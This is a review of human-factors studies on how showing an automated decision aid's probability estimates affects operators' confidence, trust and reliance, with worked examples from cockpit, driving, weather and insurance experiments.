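# How Displayed Probabilities Affect Operators' Confidence in Automated Decision-Support Systems

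## What the system shows the operator, and what is measured

A decision-support system, or decision aid, is software that recommends a diagnosis or an action while a person, the operator, makes the final decision. Many such systems display, beside the advice, their own estimate of the probability that it is correct in the present case. Designers hope that operators will rely on the advice when this probability is high and check it more closely when it is low. Since about 1990, human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tested whether operators do this. Their results conflict, partly because they use the word "confidence" for different things and have made different comparisons.

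*Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft* (Endsley and Kiris, 1993) uses the example of a driver choosing a road. The driver reaches the outskirts of a town, running late, with money for only four gallons of fuel. An advisory system lists three roads with a percentage beside each. The fastest takes 2 hours 10 minutes and burns 4.2 gallons (25%), the next takes 2 hours 30 minutes and 3.2 gallons (63%), and the slowest takes 3 hours 5 minutes and 3.0 gallons (12%). The paper's main interest is the cockpit version, in which the screen showed a picture of the tactical situation next to three courses of action, each with a probability. The pilot had to check the advice against that picture and his own experience, without figures like the driver's fuel and travel times.

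The 63% is an estimate for this one choice of road. It differs from the system's overall reliability, which is the share of all its cases in which the advice is correct. A system with an overall reliability of 75% may display 95% in one case and 55% in the next. The displayed figure can also be wrong, since the system computes it from the same rules and data as the advice.

### Why designers considered showing probabilities

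In the 1980s several countries' air forces were exploring expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from specialists, as aids for pilots of future combat aircraft. In *Workload and Situation Awareness in Future Aircraft*, Emerson, Reising and Britten-Austin (1987) described a crew of one human and one electronic member. They saw flying becoming less physical and more mental, and wanted to divide the mental work between the two.

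Endsley and Kiris point out in their introduction that a pilot in an older cockpit knew which sensor had produced a reading and knew that sensor's weaknesses, so he could judge how far to trust it. An expert system acting as an electronic crew member collects the readings itself, combines them and gives the pilot a conclusion. Unless the designer makes up for the lost information, they argue, the pilot knows less about the quality of the evidence with the system than without it.

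According to Endsley and Kiris, Emerson and his co-authors described two ways of handling the uncertainty. The system could attach probability "tags" to the options and let the pilot decide, or it could decide by programmed rules. Tags require attention at moments when a pilot has little to give. Programmed rules avoid this, but the pilot may lose information about the situation and the rejected options that he will need later in the flight. Endsley and Kiris add that many pilots preferred to see the probabilities and make the decision themselves.

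The preference recurs in a series of workshops that the 1987 paper helped to start. In the proceedings of the 1990 meeting, *The Human-Electronic Crew* (Emerson, Reinecke and colleagues, 1992), Hicks and Ross reported interviews with a small group of pilots. Most wanted to see at least some of how an automated system reached its decisions, although Hicks and Ross noted that this could add to the workload. The pilots doubted that seeing the reasoning would make them trust the system, and thought they would come to trust it when it was repeatedly right more often than they were.

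Selcon and Taylor, of the Royal Air Force Institute of Aviation Medicine, argued in the same proceedings that the computer should combine the evidence and the pilot should make a judgement from the result. They reasoned that people are good at such judgements but poor at combining many uncertain pieces of evidence statistically, which computers do well. Showing a single probability for each option makes this division possible. It also suits a pilot who is short of time. The expert systems of that period could often explain how and why they had reached a conclusion, but Endsley and Kiris thought such explanations far too cumbersome to use in flight when time was short.

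Endsley and Kiris cite earlier doubts about showing operators numerical probabilities. Kidd and Cooper had observed in 1985 that users of a fault-diagnosis system did not easily understand them, and Klein and Calderwood suspected in 1986 that decision makers under pressure would take more readily to analogies and typical cases. Designers therefore had plausible reasons both to include the probability tags and to worry about them, and the choice depended on how operators would use the numbers.

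### Three kinds of confidence

Researchers have measured three things that they call confidence. Decision confidence is how sure operators are that their own decision is right. Experimenters usually ask them to rate it, for instance from 1 to 10. Trust is the operator's attitude towards the system as a whole, which a questionnaire can measure. Reliance is how often the operator follows the system's advice.

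The distinction between trust and reliance owes much to *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help us reach our goals when the outcome is uncertain and we are exposed to the consequences. In a sequence they take from social psychology, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust therefore influences reliance, but so do other factors, such as workload, lack of time, the effort of using the system and operators' confidence in their own ability.

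An operator's reliance on a system, trust in it, and confidence in the resulting decision can differ. A junior doctor alone on a night ward, for example, has a patient whose rash she does not recognise. The hospital's diagnostic system was wrong twice last week, and she would rate its trustworthiness 2 out of 7 on a questionnaire. She still treats the patient for the condition it suggests because she has no better idea and nobody to call. Her reliance is complete, but her trust is low, and she might rate her confidence in her decision 3 out of 10. A senior dermatologist may trust the same system well enough but hardly ever use it, because entering the findings takes longer than making the diagnosis. A doctor who had already reached the diagnosis alone may feel more confident when the system agrees, but act no differently.

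Lee and See mention a real case similar to the junior doctor's. Drivers who had little trust in automated hazard signs and little confidence in their own judgement faced a "double-bind", and their workload rose. Lee and See also report that operators with low self-confidence tend to rely more on automation. Counting how often operators follow advice can therefore overstate how much they believe in the system, especially among novices.

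More trust is not the goal in any case. Lee and See tell designers to aim for appropriate trust, and they describe it by three properties:

- Calibration is the match between the level of trust and what the system can really do. Trust above that level is overtrust and can lead operators to use the system where they should not; trust below it, which Lee and See call distrust, can lead them to reject help that they need.
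- Resolution is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. An operator whose trust barely moves between a system that is right half the time and one that is nearly always right has poor resolution.
- Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function of the system, or to a particular moment. With high temporal specificity, trust rises and falls as the system's capability does.

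A displayed probability relates most directly to the last of these, because it changes from case to case. A questionnaire that operators fill in once, at the end of a session, yields a single score for the whole system, so it cannot show whether their trust changed with the probability from one case to the next.

### Calibration of the displayed probability

Calibration has a stricter meaning for probabilities than for attitudes. A system's probabilities are calibrated if they match the actual frequencies, so that 80% of the advice it rates at 80% is correct. Checking this requires grouping many cases by the displayed value and counting how often the advice was correct in each group. The invented counts below compare two systems that display the same values.

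| Displayed probability | Cases | Correct advice, calibrated system | Correct advice, overconfident system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 80 |
| 55% | 100 | 55 | 40 |
| All cases | 200 | 150 | 120 |

The average displayed probability is 75% in both columns. Overall reliability is also 75% for the calibrated system, but only 60% for the overconfident one. Real counts vary by chance. In 100 cases displayed at 55%, a perfectly calibrated system will often produce 50 or 60 correct answers instead of 55, so a small sample cannot establish whether a system is calibrated.

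Calibration alone does not make a display useful. A system that showed 75% in all 200 cases would be calibrated if 150 of its answers were correct, but an operator could not use the number to decide which answers to doubt. To help with that decision, the probabilities have to differ between cases, and answers shown with high probabilities have to be correct more often than those shown with low ones.

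Operators' confidence in their decisions can be tested in the same way. If operators say they are 80% sure of their decisions and 80% of those decisions are right, their confidence is calibrated. A display can worsen this calibration by making operators more confident without making them right more often, even if the probabilities it shows are themselves calibrated.

### The effect of showing and the effect of the value

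Experiments can measure two effects of a displayed probability: the effect of showing it and the effect of its value. To measure the effect of showing it, experimenters must compare operators who see a probability with a control group that receives the same advice without one. They can measure the effect of its value without a control group, by comparing high-probability and low-probability cases among operators who see the number.

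The two effects can differ completely. Suppose two groups work through the calibrated system's 200 cases in the table above. Operators in the group that sees no probabilities cannot tell good advice from bad, and they accept 60% of the advice throughout.

| Advice accepted | In the 100 cases at 95% | In the 100 cases at 55% | In all 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators who see the probability | 80 | 40 | 120 |
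| Operators who see none | 60 | 60 | 120 |

The displayed value has a large effect on reliance, 40 percentage points. Showing the probability has no effect on overall reliance, because the increase in strong cases exactly offsets the decrease in weak ones. Changes in ratings of decision confidence can cancel in the same way, so operators may respond strongly to high and low values even when the display does not change their average confidence.

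The effect of showing also depends on the mix of cases. If 150 of the 200 cases had carried the 95% figure, operators who accepted advice at the same two rates would have accepted 140 recommendations. If the other group still accepted 60%, the effect of showing would be ten percentage points, even though operators responded to each value as before.

The effect of showing a probability also depends on what operators assume when they see no number. Operators who assume that unmarked advice is nearly certain will read 63% as a warning, while those who assume it is little better than a guess will find the same number reassuring. Showing a probability can also have an effect even when its value has none. For instance, the mere presence of a percentage might make the advice look scientific, and operators might accept 80 recommendations in each column.

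### Telling correct advice from incorrect advice

Both groups in the table accepted 120 recommendations, but not the same ones. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well operators can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and how willing they are to accept advice in general. The signal here is that the advice is correct, so accepting correct advice is a hit and rejecting it is a miss. Accepting incorrect advice is a false alarm, and rejecting it is a correct rejection. In research on alarms, the signal is more often the dangerous event itself, so the same terms can refer to different things in different studies.

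Let H be the share of correct advice that the operator accepts, and F the share of incorrect advice that he or she accepts. The function z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve: 0 for one half, positive above it and negative below. Sensitivity and bias are then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means the operator accepts correct and incorrect advice at the same rate. A negative c means the operator tends to accept advice, and a positive c means the operator tends to reject it.

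If the operators who see the probability accept correct and incorrect recommendations at the same rate within each displayed value, their 80 acceptances at 95% include 76 correct recommendations and 4 incorrect ones. Their 40 acceptances at 55% include 22 correct and 18 incorrect. In total, they accept 98 of the 150 correct recommendations (hits) and 22 of the 50 incorrect ones (false alarms), so H = 0.653 and F = 0.44. The z values are 0.394 and −0.151, which give d′ = 0.394 + 0.151, or about 0.55, and c = −½(0.394 − 0.151), or about −0.12.

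| Operators | Correct advice accepted, of 150 | Incorrect advice accepted, of 50 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See no probability | 90 | 30 | 0 | −0.25 |
| See the probability | 98 | 22 | 0.55 | −0.12 |
| See it and are readier to accept | 125 | 33 | 0.55 | −0.69 |

The display raised sensitivity from zero to 0.55 without changing total reliance. The operators in the last row discriminate equally well but accept recommendations more readily. They accept 158, and an observer who counted only reliance might credit the display with an improvement, even though the increase is due entirely to a bias toward accepting.

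But bias can also help operators judge advice correctly. Operators who accept advice more readily judge it correctly in 142 of the 200 cases (125 hits and 17 correct rejections), compared with 126 for those who are more hesitant. Someone who accepted every recommendation without looking at the screen would be correct in 150 cases, since even the advice at 55% is right more often than not. How cautious operators should be depends on the system's overall reliability and on whether accepting bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

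## Confidence in one's own decision

Operators who can tell good advice from bad may still feel unsure of their own decisions. Selcon's *Decision Support in the Cockpit* (1990) is an early source for the claim that displayed probabilities raise decision confidence. In two studies of driving and navigation decisions, his participants decided faster and felt more confident when an expert system showed clearly different probabilities for their options. When the probabilities were nearly equal, participants gained neither benefit and, according to Endsley and Kiris's summary, took longer to decide than they did with no probabilities at all.

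The road example shows why the difference between the values might matter. A driver who sees 25%, 63% and 12% has a clear favourite. If the display showed 35%, 34% and 31% instead, the driver would have three more numbers to read and no better reason to prefer any of the roads. A driver who had already chosen the two-lane highway might even begin to doubt that choice. The strength of a recommendation also depends on how far the highest value is above the others. A top value of 48% is a fairly strong recommendation if the other two options are at 26% each, but barely a recommendation if the second option is at 47%.

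### The experiment with pilots and students

Endsley and Kiris wanted to find the best way to present such probabilities in a cockpit. They expected that every format they tested would make participants more confident than a control group. The participants were 45 male US Air Force pilots and 45 Texas Tech University students who had never flown an aircraft. The pilots averaged 2,092 flying hours, and a third reported combat experience.

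Each participant used one of five displays. Four showed the system's assessment of the three options as percentages, words (high, medium or low), thermometer-like bars, or ranks from 1 to 3. The control group saw only the options. Everyone worked through ten aircraft scenarios, choosing, for instance, between attacking one target, several targets or all of them, and then through six driving scenarios adapted from Selcon's. The expert system was a simulation based on information from ten experienced fighter pilots. Participants rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 10 only twice, after the last aircraft scenario and after the last driving scenario.

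The display format made no significant difference to these ratings. Endsley and Kiris used an analysis of variance, which compares the variation between the groups' average ratings with the variation within the groups. The ratio, F, tends to be close to 1 when only chance separates the groups, and it was below 1 for the display format (F(4,157) = 0.65, p = .63). Only the task had a significant effect, with an average rating of 7.1 for the aircraft scenarios and 7.6 for the driving scenarios.

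According to the abstract on the report's cover sheet, both the coding of the information and the participants' experience affected their confidence, but the analysis of variance supports neither claim. The difference between pilots and students had a p value of .075. The interaction between display and experience (whether the displays affected pilots and students differently) had a p value of .073. Both values are above the .05 level that Endsley and Kiris applied to confidence.

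The display also did not change what participants chose. In the aircraft task, students picked an option other than the best one 42% of the time and pilots 23% of the time. In the driving task, the figures were 8.8% and 4.6%. Students were equally likely to pick a low-probability option whether or not they could see the probabilities, even though they had no flying experience to rely on. Endsley and Kiris suspected that the students were guessing, but pure guessing among three options would miss the best one about 67% of the time, so the students must have used the tactical picture or common sense to some extent.

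The displays did affect how long participants took:

| Display | Mean decision time, both tasks |
|---|---|
| Words (high, medium, low) | 10.0 s |
| Ranks | 12.3 s |
| No information (control) | 12.9 s |
| Bars | 14.0 s |
| Percentages | 14.7 s |

With both tasks combined, only words differed significantly from the control condition. In the separate tasks, percentages and bars slowed participants in the aircraft task, while words and ranks sped them up in the driving task. Students who saw percentages in the driving task were the slowest group, at 23.2 seconds, and pilots who saw words in the aircraft task were the fastest, at 8.7 seconds. Endsley and Kiris concluded that participants had combined the probabilities with their own reasoning, which slowed them in some formats and sped them up in others. They doubted the benefit enough to suggest that designers look for ways to present advice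 without probabilities.

The differences in decision time are less certain than the published significance levels suggest. The analysis treated 1,425 decision times as if each came from a different person, but they came from 90 people who made up to 16 decisions each. A few consistently slow readers in one group could produce much of the difference between two displays. The analysis of confidence has the same problem to a lesser degree, with 177 ratings from 90 people. The problem usually makes differences between groups look more significant than they are, so it cannot explain why the confidence ratings showed no difference.

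### Possible reasons for the conflict

Selcon's study and Endsley and Kiris's study used similar driving problems, and both compared participants who saw probabilities with participants who did not. Their results most likely differ because the participants rated their confidence at different times. A participant who gives one rating after ten aircraft scenarios has to average over clear cases and close ones, so higher confidence in the clear cases and lower confidence in the close ones could cancel out. Endsley and Kiris therefore could not have seen the pattern that Selcon reported, even if it was present in their data.

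The groups were also small, with only nine pilots and nine students using each of the five displays. Given the error variance of 2.84 that Endsley and Kiris report, the average ratings for two displays would have had to differ by roughly 0.8 of a point on the ten-point scale for the experiment to detect a difference, even if each person's two ratings count as independent. If clear probabilities raised confidence by a full point, close ones had no effect, and half the scenarios were clear, the average rating would rise by half a point, which the experiment would probably have missed. The result is therefore good evidence against a large effect on average confidence, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

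The ease of the driving task may also partly explain the lack of an effect. Participants could work out most of the answers from the fuel and travel times on the screen, and they found the best option about 93% of the time. A displayed probability can add little to someone's confidence in an answer they have just worked out. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Selcon had used the same kind of problem and found an effect.

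Endsley and Kiris also suggested that the students may not have trusted the system or may not have cared how the scenarios turned out. The procedure did little to build trust. The next scenario began as soon as the participant had chosen, so nobody could learn from the outcomes whether the options with high probabilities were usually right.

The control group saw three options with no sign of which one the system preferred. Designers usually want to compare advice that includes a probability with advice that doesn't, but here the groups shown probabilities also received advice that the control group lacked. This should have made an increase in confidence easier to find, so the control condition cannot explain the missing effect. The ranks are closer to advice without a probability, since they told participants which option the system put first but not by how much. Confidence did not differ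 significantly between the ranks and the percentages either.

A better test would separate clear cases from close ones, but close cases may also be harder. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, had participants answer customer emails by choosing from eight reply templates, which a simulated AI system had ranked. In two emails the correct reply ranked second. Of the 53 participants who saw decimal scores, 51 chose it when the top two scores were 0.50 and 0.24, but only 35 did when the scores were 0.57 and 0.43. One would expect the opposite, since close scores give more reason to consider the second option. Markus and colleagues warn that the emails may not have been equally hard. They measured correct answers rather than confidence, but unequal difficulty would also affect confidence ratings, because people will feel less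 sure of harder cases whatever the display shows. A control group that solves the same problems without probabilities guards against mistaking this effect for an effect of the display.

### Ratings after each decision

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, avoided the problem of the single rating by asking participants to rate their confidence from 1 to 7 after each of eight claims. The 208 participants, recruited online, checked the claims with the help of a language model. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without ever producing as much energy as went into building it. The model judged the claim false and displayed a certainty of 31%. Participants could open two documents that the model had based its verdict on. They then had up to five minutes to choose between using the model's prediction and doing more research.

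Participants were more confident in their decisions when the displayed certainty was above 50% than when it was below (F(1,207) = 27.9, partial η² = .12). The partial η² means that the level of certainty accounts for about 12% of the variation in the ratings, after excluding stable differences between people and the effects of the other factors in the design. Sun (2026), the paper's second author after Warren, reprints the study as a chapter of a University of Copenhagen doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, so the paper and the thesis count as one piece of evidence.

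Every participant saw a certainty figure, so this effect comes from the figure's value, not from displaying it. The groups differed in the written explanations they received. One group read why the system had reached its verdict, another read why it was more or less certain, and a third read only a sentence giving the verdict and the percentage. The type of explanation had no effect on confidence.

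Even the effect of the certainty value may not be due to the number on the screen. Warren and colleagues used four claims with high certainty and four with low certainty, and the language model had calculated the certainty from the same documents that participants could read. Contradictions between the documents may lower the model's certainty, but they also make the claim harder for a reader to judge. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants reported basing their decisions on the evidence 68% of the time and on the AI's certainty 31% of the time. Some participants without a written explanation said that a low percentage had made them more sceptical, so the number probably had some influence. Measuring this influence would require showing different people different percentages for the same claim.

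The meaning of a confidence rating also depends on whether the participant chose to use the AI's prediction or to ask for more research. A person can choose more research because she is very sure it is necessary or because she is unsure of everything. Participants used the AI's prediction in 63% of high-certainty cases and 47% of low-certainty cases. Because low certainty led more people to choose research, the lower ratings may partly reflect how people feel about that choice. In an early version of the task, participants only judged whether each claim was true. Warren and colleagues changed it after trial sessions in which people read the documents and paid little attention to the AI.

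The accuracy of the advice did not justify the extra confidence, whatever its cause. By design, half of the high-certainty verdicts were wrong, as were half of the low-certainty ones. Warren and colleagues derived the percentage from the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how evenly the model divides its probability between the possible verdicts, so it was not a probability of being correct in the ordinary sense. If the only possible verdicts were true and false, a participant who read 31% as the chance that "false" was right would have wrongly concluded that "true" was the better answer.

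### Confidence and accuracy in a weather task

Parmar and Thomas (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, measured whether people's confidence matches the results of their decisions, while the studies described so far measured whether people feel more confident. They gave students a simplified version of a pilot's problem. A radar image showed thunderstorms and a planned route, and the student had to decide whether the aircraft would stay at least 20 nautical miles from dangerous weather for the next 45 minutes. Half of the trials showed two routes, and the student had to pick the safe one.

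The RSAT display showed the percentage probability that each route would come too close to a storm. This is the probability of danger rather than the probability that advice is correct, but a student can easily convert one into the other. According to the display, a student who judges a route "unsafe" at 89% has an 89% chance of being right, as does one who judges a route "safe" at 11%.

Parmar and Thomas analysed the decisions of 324 students in four groups. One group saw only the radar image. The other three also saw probabilities of differing accuracy, which the researchers had generated from the recorded movements of past storms. The least accurate version matched what forecasters could achieve at the time, and the most accurate far exceeded it. Students first made 20 training decisions and saw after each one how the storm had moved. They then followed ten new storms, making four decisions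 about each and receiving feedback only after the fourth. After every decision they rated how confident they were that it was correct.

To compare confidence with results, Parmar and Thomas used the Brier score. For N decisions it is

BS = (1/N) Σ (cₜ − oₜ)²

where cₜ is the stated confidence in decision t, as a number from 0 to 1, and oₜ is 1 if the decision was correct and 0 if it was wrong. A student who is 90% confident and right adds only 0.01 to the sum, but one who is 90% confident and wrong adds 0.81. Lower scores are better. Someone who always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25, whatever happens.

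| Group | Tool's own score | Students, all decisions | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar image only | none | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Least accurate tool | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Moderately accurate tool | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Most accurate tool | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Without the tool, the students' confidence was almost useless as a guide to whether they were right. Their score of 0.24 (lower is better) was barely better than what they would have earned by reporting 50% every time. Scores improved as the tool became more accurate, and the groups differed significantly (χ²(3) = 90.73, p < .0001). Compared with the group that had only the radar image, the tools reduced the score by 8%, 26% and 41%, with the smallest reduction coming from the tool that was realistic at the time.

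The students did worse than the tool in all three groups. Parmar and Thomas write at one point that the students' scores were "lower" than the tool's, which would mean they did better, but the table and conclusion both show that they did worse. Parmar and Thomas interpret the students' worse performance to mean that they did not use all the information in the display.

The Brier scores do not quite show that the students' confidence matched their accuracy. Parmar and Thomas treat the score as a measure of calibration, but it also improves when people make better decisions. A student who is right in 60% of cases and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A student who is right in 80% of cases and always reports 80% is equally well calibrated but gets a better (lower) score of 0.16. If the second student always reported 100%, she would be badly overconfident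 but would still score better than the first student, at 0.20. The tools helped students tell safe routes from unsafe ones, and this may account for some or all of the improvement in their Brier scores. A better score also does not show whether students felt more confident on average, because a student can improve it by becoming less confident in decisions that turn out to be wrong.

The displayed probabilities were not an ideal guide to confidence either. Parmar and Thomas describe the most accurate tool as giving an average probability of 80% to routes that would meet dangerous weather and 20% to the others. If every route had carried exactly those figures, a student who called everything above 50% unsafe would always have been right. That student should have been close to 100% confident, and would have been underconfident if they had copied the tool's 80%.

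Scores also varied much more between students with the most accurate tool (variance 0.008) than with the radar image alone (0.002). Training scores correlated more strongly with test scores among students who used that tool (r = .76) than among those without a tool (r = .38). This may be because some students learned to base their confidence on the displayed probability while others kept trusting their own view of the storm.

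Practice widened the gap between the group with the most accurate tool and the group without one, from 0.08 in training to 0.12 in the test. Feedback may be one reason why these students used the probabilities and those in Endsley and Kiris's study did not, although the tasks were too different for a firm comparison.

The experiment provides little evidence about pilots. In a master's thesis on the same experiment, *Effects of Probabilistic Flight-Route Risk Estimates for Enhanced Decisions (FRREED)*, which uses an earlier name for the tool, Parmar (2020) reports that 21 pilots took part online. Of the almost 315 who opened the link, 70% went no further than the consent form. The pilots were in groups of two, seven, seven and five, and the group of two saw no probabilities. Parmar saw no large difference between pilots and students in the share of correct decisions, but considered the pilots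 too few for further analysis and left them out of the results on confidence. It is therefore still unclear whether displaying the risk brings pilots' confidence closer to their accuracy.

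## Trust in the system as a whole

Operators who see a probability may feel no surer of their own decisions and still change their opinion of the system. Designers usually hope for a better opinion. The argument for expecting one has two premises:

1. A system that displays the chance that its advice is right gives operators information that its designers could have left out, so operators regard it as open.
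2. Operators trust a system more when they regard it as open.

If both premises hold, operators who see probabilities should trust the system more than operators who see only the advice.

Price's *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (2012) gives some support for the second premise. Lee and See list a system's "process", meaning how it works, as one source of trust, and Price counts openness as part of process. She also compares machines with human advisers. People who have no experience of an adviser look for other signs, such as how sure the adviser seems, and a displayed probability is like a friend giving the odds that their advice is right. This should matter most to consumers, who may use a system only once and never learn how often it is right.

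Displaying a probability shows operators that the advice can be wrong. Operators who had assumed that advice shown without a probability was almost certainly right may appreciate the openness but trust the system less.

### Choosing a prescription plan

Price tested this with 100 adults aged 18 to 27, who had to choose prescription drug insurance. The screen listed 15 plans with their monthly premium, annual deductible, satisfaction rating and "gap coverage", which is coverage during a period when patients would otherwise pay for their drugs themselves. In one question, participants had 45 seconds to find the plan with the most gap coverage, a premium under $325 and the lowest deductible. Only one plan met all three criteria, and five others met two.

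A decision aid recommended one plan. Participants could agree, disagree and pick from four possible answers, or "peek" at those answers before deciding, which delayed them by ten seconds. Four groups of 20 also saw the aid's confidence in its recommendation, which was 25%, 50% or 75%. One group saw it as a number, another as a pie chart with the number, and a third as a verbal category with the number. The fourth saw a simple drawn face without a number, sad at 25%, neutral at 50% and happy at 75%. A fifth group of 20 saw only the recommendation. Price expected the faces and categories to produce the most trust, because people react to emotional signals with little effort.

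Each participant used two versions of the aid. In the first, the displayed probabilities were accurate, so recommendations shown at 25% were right a quarter of the time. The second was right 67% of the time whatever probability it displayed. The experimenters told participants only that both were mostly reliable. After each question, participants rated from 1 to 7 how trustworthy the aid was and how confident they were in their answer, then learned whether their answer was correct.

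Price also scored what she called behavioural trust, a form of reliance. Participants scored 4 for agreeing at once, 3 for peeking and then agreeing, 2 for peeking and then disagreeing, and 1 for disagreeing at once.

| Version of the aid | Value | Trust rating, groups with a display | Behaviour score, groups with a display | Behaviour score, no display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate values | 25% | 3.71 | 2.10 | 2.19 |
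| | 50% | 4.14 | 2.62 | 2.49 |
| | 75% | 4.68 | 3.15 | 2.94 |
| Always 67% reliable | 25% | 4.10 | 2.64 | 2.78 |
| | 50% | 4.60 | 3.38 | 3.54 |
| | 75% | 4.62 | 3.13 | 2.99 |

The four displays did not differ significantly in their effect on trust ratings (p = .23) or behaviour (p = .95). Price writes that her planned analysis of all five groups also found no differences, but she gives no figures for it.

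The averages that Price does report suggest that the displays may have lowered trust. The control group's average rating was 4.70 with the accurate version at the 50% level, and 4.95 at 25% and 5.28 at 50% with the other version. The groups with a display gave ratings 0.56 to 0.85 points lower in the same cases. Given the spread of the ratings and the size of the groups, each gap is roughly two to three standard errors, and an analysis of five groups at once can easily miss a difference between one group and the rest. These gaps call for caution, though, because Price reported the three averages for being part of significant comparisons within the control group, and because the pie-chart group was about five years younger than the control group. The averages hint that displays lower trust and don't support the claim that they raise it.

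Such a drop could be due to what participants heard beforehand. A control participant who heard "mostly reliable" might have assumed that the aid was right about 75% of the time, whereas the displayed values averaged 50%. With the accurate version, trust ratings rose by about 0.2 of a point for every ten percentage points on the display, so a shortfall of 25 percentage points would lower trust by about half a point. Openness about the probabilities would have had to raise trust by that much just to offset this. The experimenters also told the display groups, but not the control group, about things that might go wrong. They explained that a low value could mean that the aid had too little information or degraded information, or that several plans were very similar.

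### Why the display changed so little

The two behaviour columns in the table are almost the same. Participants without a display also disagreed more often when the accurate version was less reliable, although they saw no warning on the screen. Price suggests that participants relied on what they could learn for themselves about the aid's reliability. They received feedback after each question and could compare the recommended plan with the criteria.

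Checking the plan matters more than feedback. Feedback over dozens of questions can give someone a general impression of the aid, but it cannot show that the next recommendation is wrong. People could learn this from the table of plans, with more certainty than any percentage could give them. The task is therefore a poor substitute for the cockpit, where a pilot often cannot check the system's conclusion against the original readings. Price also suggests that the drawn faces may have been too crude to affect people's feelings, and that a general distrust of insurance companies may have extended to the aid.

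One of Price's interpretations does not fit the data. With the version that was always 67% reliable, behaviour scores were highest at the 50% level. Price thinks this middle value confused participants and led them to check more, but higher scores mean less checking. The control group, which never saw the 50%, also scored highest at that level, so the recommendations Price assigned to it were probably easier to accept.

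The displayed value slightly affected decision confidence. Participants with a display rated their confidence in their answers at 5.31 when the value was 75% and 5.05 when it was 25% (F(2,76) = 9.98, partial η² = .12). The control group's confidence did not differ significantly between the same sets of questions, which makes it less likely that the low-value questions were harder, as the low-certainty claims may have been in Warren and colleagues' study. However, the control group had only 20 people, compared with 80 who had a display, so a quarter-point difference was less likely to be detected in it.

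The displayed value also affected trust from question to question. With the accurate version, trust ratings in the display groups rose by almost one point as the value went from 25% to 75%, while the control group's ratings did not change significantly. Still, the display groups' highest average, 4.68, was just below the lowest average Price reports for the control group. Displaying the value seems to have reduced participants' trust in the aid when the value was low without increasing it when the value was high.

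*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several ways of presenting AI advice and also found that average trust was relatively stable across them. However, participants who saw the AI's confidence level scored highest on a measure of how much their trust had changed. The paper suggests that they adjusted their trust by comparing the AI's confidence with their own. If some gained trust and others lost it, the average could stay about the same.

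### NASA's diversion planner

Airline pilots reported more trust in a planning tool when it gave them more information. The tool, developed by NASA, recommends an airport and runway when an aircraft cannot land where planned. *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) describes an earlier simulator study in which many pilots preferred long runways to shorter ones with better weather, and those who chose badly tended to crash. Ho and colleagues thought the pilots might have chosen differently if they had known the risks.

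Ho and colleagues therefore added information to the planner in two steps. The basic display gave the recommendation and facts about the airport, runway and weather. The second display added the probability of landing at the first attempt. The third added reasons, such as a crosswind too strong for a safe landing. Twelve airline pilots worked through emergencies on slides and rated their trust after using each display. In half of the emergencies, the pilots had information that the planner lacked, such as that a passenger needed a doctor. The researchers concluded that trust depended on how much the display revealed.

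In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested the three displays in a realistic simulation. Each pilot acted as a ground dispatcher who had to find landing sites for six aircraft at once under time pressure. The best option had a probability between 0.8 and 1.0 for three of the aircraft, and between 0.4 and 0.65 for the other three. Each pilot used every display in two scenarios and then rated seven statements about trust, such as whether they would feel comfortable relying on the planner in future.

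Lyons, Sadler and colleagues (2017) analysed these ratings in *Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design*, though they report 13 pilots and Sadler and colleagues report 12. Trust was highest when the display included reasons and lowest when it gave only the recommendation, and it differed significantly across the three displays (F(2,22) = 4.39, p < .05). Lyons and colleagues attribute the increase to the reasons, but their test shows only that the three averages were not all equal. They do not report separate tests for adding the probability and adding the reasons. The result therefore supports adding both, but designers cannot rely on it as evidence that adding only a probability will increase trust.

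The pilots checked recommendations less often when the display included a probability. With the basic display, they looked up the weather report or approach chart behind a recommendation 62–65% of the time. With the probability, with or without reasons, they did so 28–34% of the time for low-risk aircraft and 41–44% for high-risk ones. For low-risk aircraft, they looked at alternatives in 74% of cases with the basic display, 38% with the probability, and 37% with both the probability and reasons. Sadler and colleagues concluded that the reasons had little or no effect on whether pilots checked.

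Less checking suggests trust in the risk estimate, but it is weak evidence of trust in the planner as a whole. A pilot under time pressure may skip the weather report because the percentage already summarises it. When the displayed probability was low, pilots looked for a better airport in 76% of cases, about as often as they did without a probability (73%). Sadler and colleagues infer that pilots believed the estimate but doubted that the planner had found the best option. They also state in the abstract that agreement with the recommendations increased, but the test of this effect was not significant (p > .10).

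Lyons and colleagues also found that pilots trusted the planner less with the basic display if they had already used a fuller one. They may have rated it lower because they knew it could provide more information than it was showing. Part of the rise in trust in the NASA study may therefore come from letting the pilots compare displays. Price's participants each saw only one kind of display, so they could not make that comparison, and neither could operators who have used only one version of a system.

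The planner's probability also meant something different from Price's. A recommendation with a 55% chance of landing at the first attempt may still be the best one available. A low figure means that the weather or the runway is bad, whereas in Price's experiment it meant that the aid itself was probably wrong. Pilots could therefore see many low figures without losing trust in the planner, so the planner study hardly tests the objection that displaying probabilities draws attention to the system's own errors.

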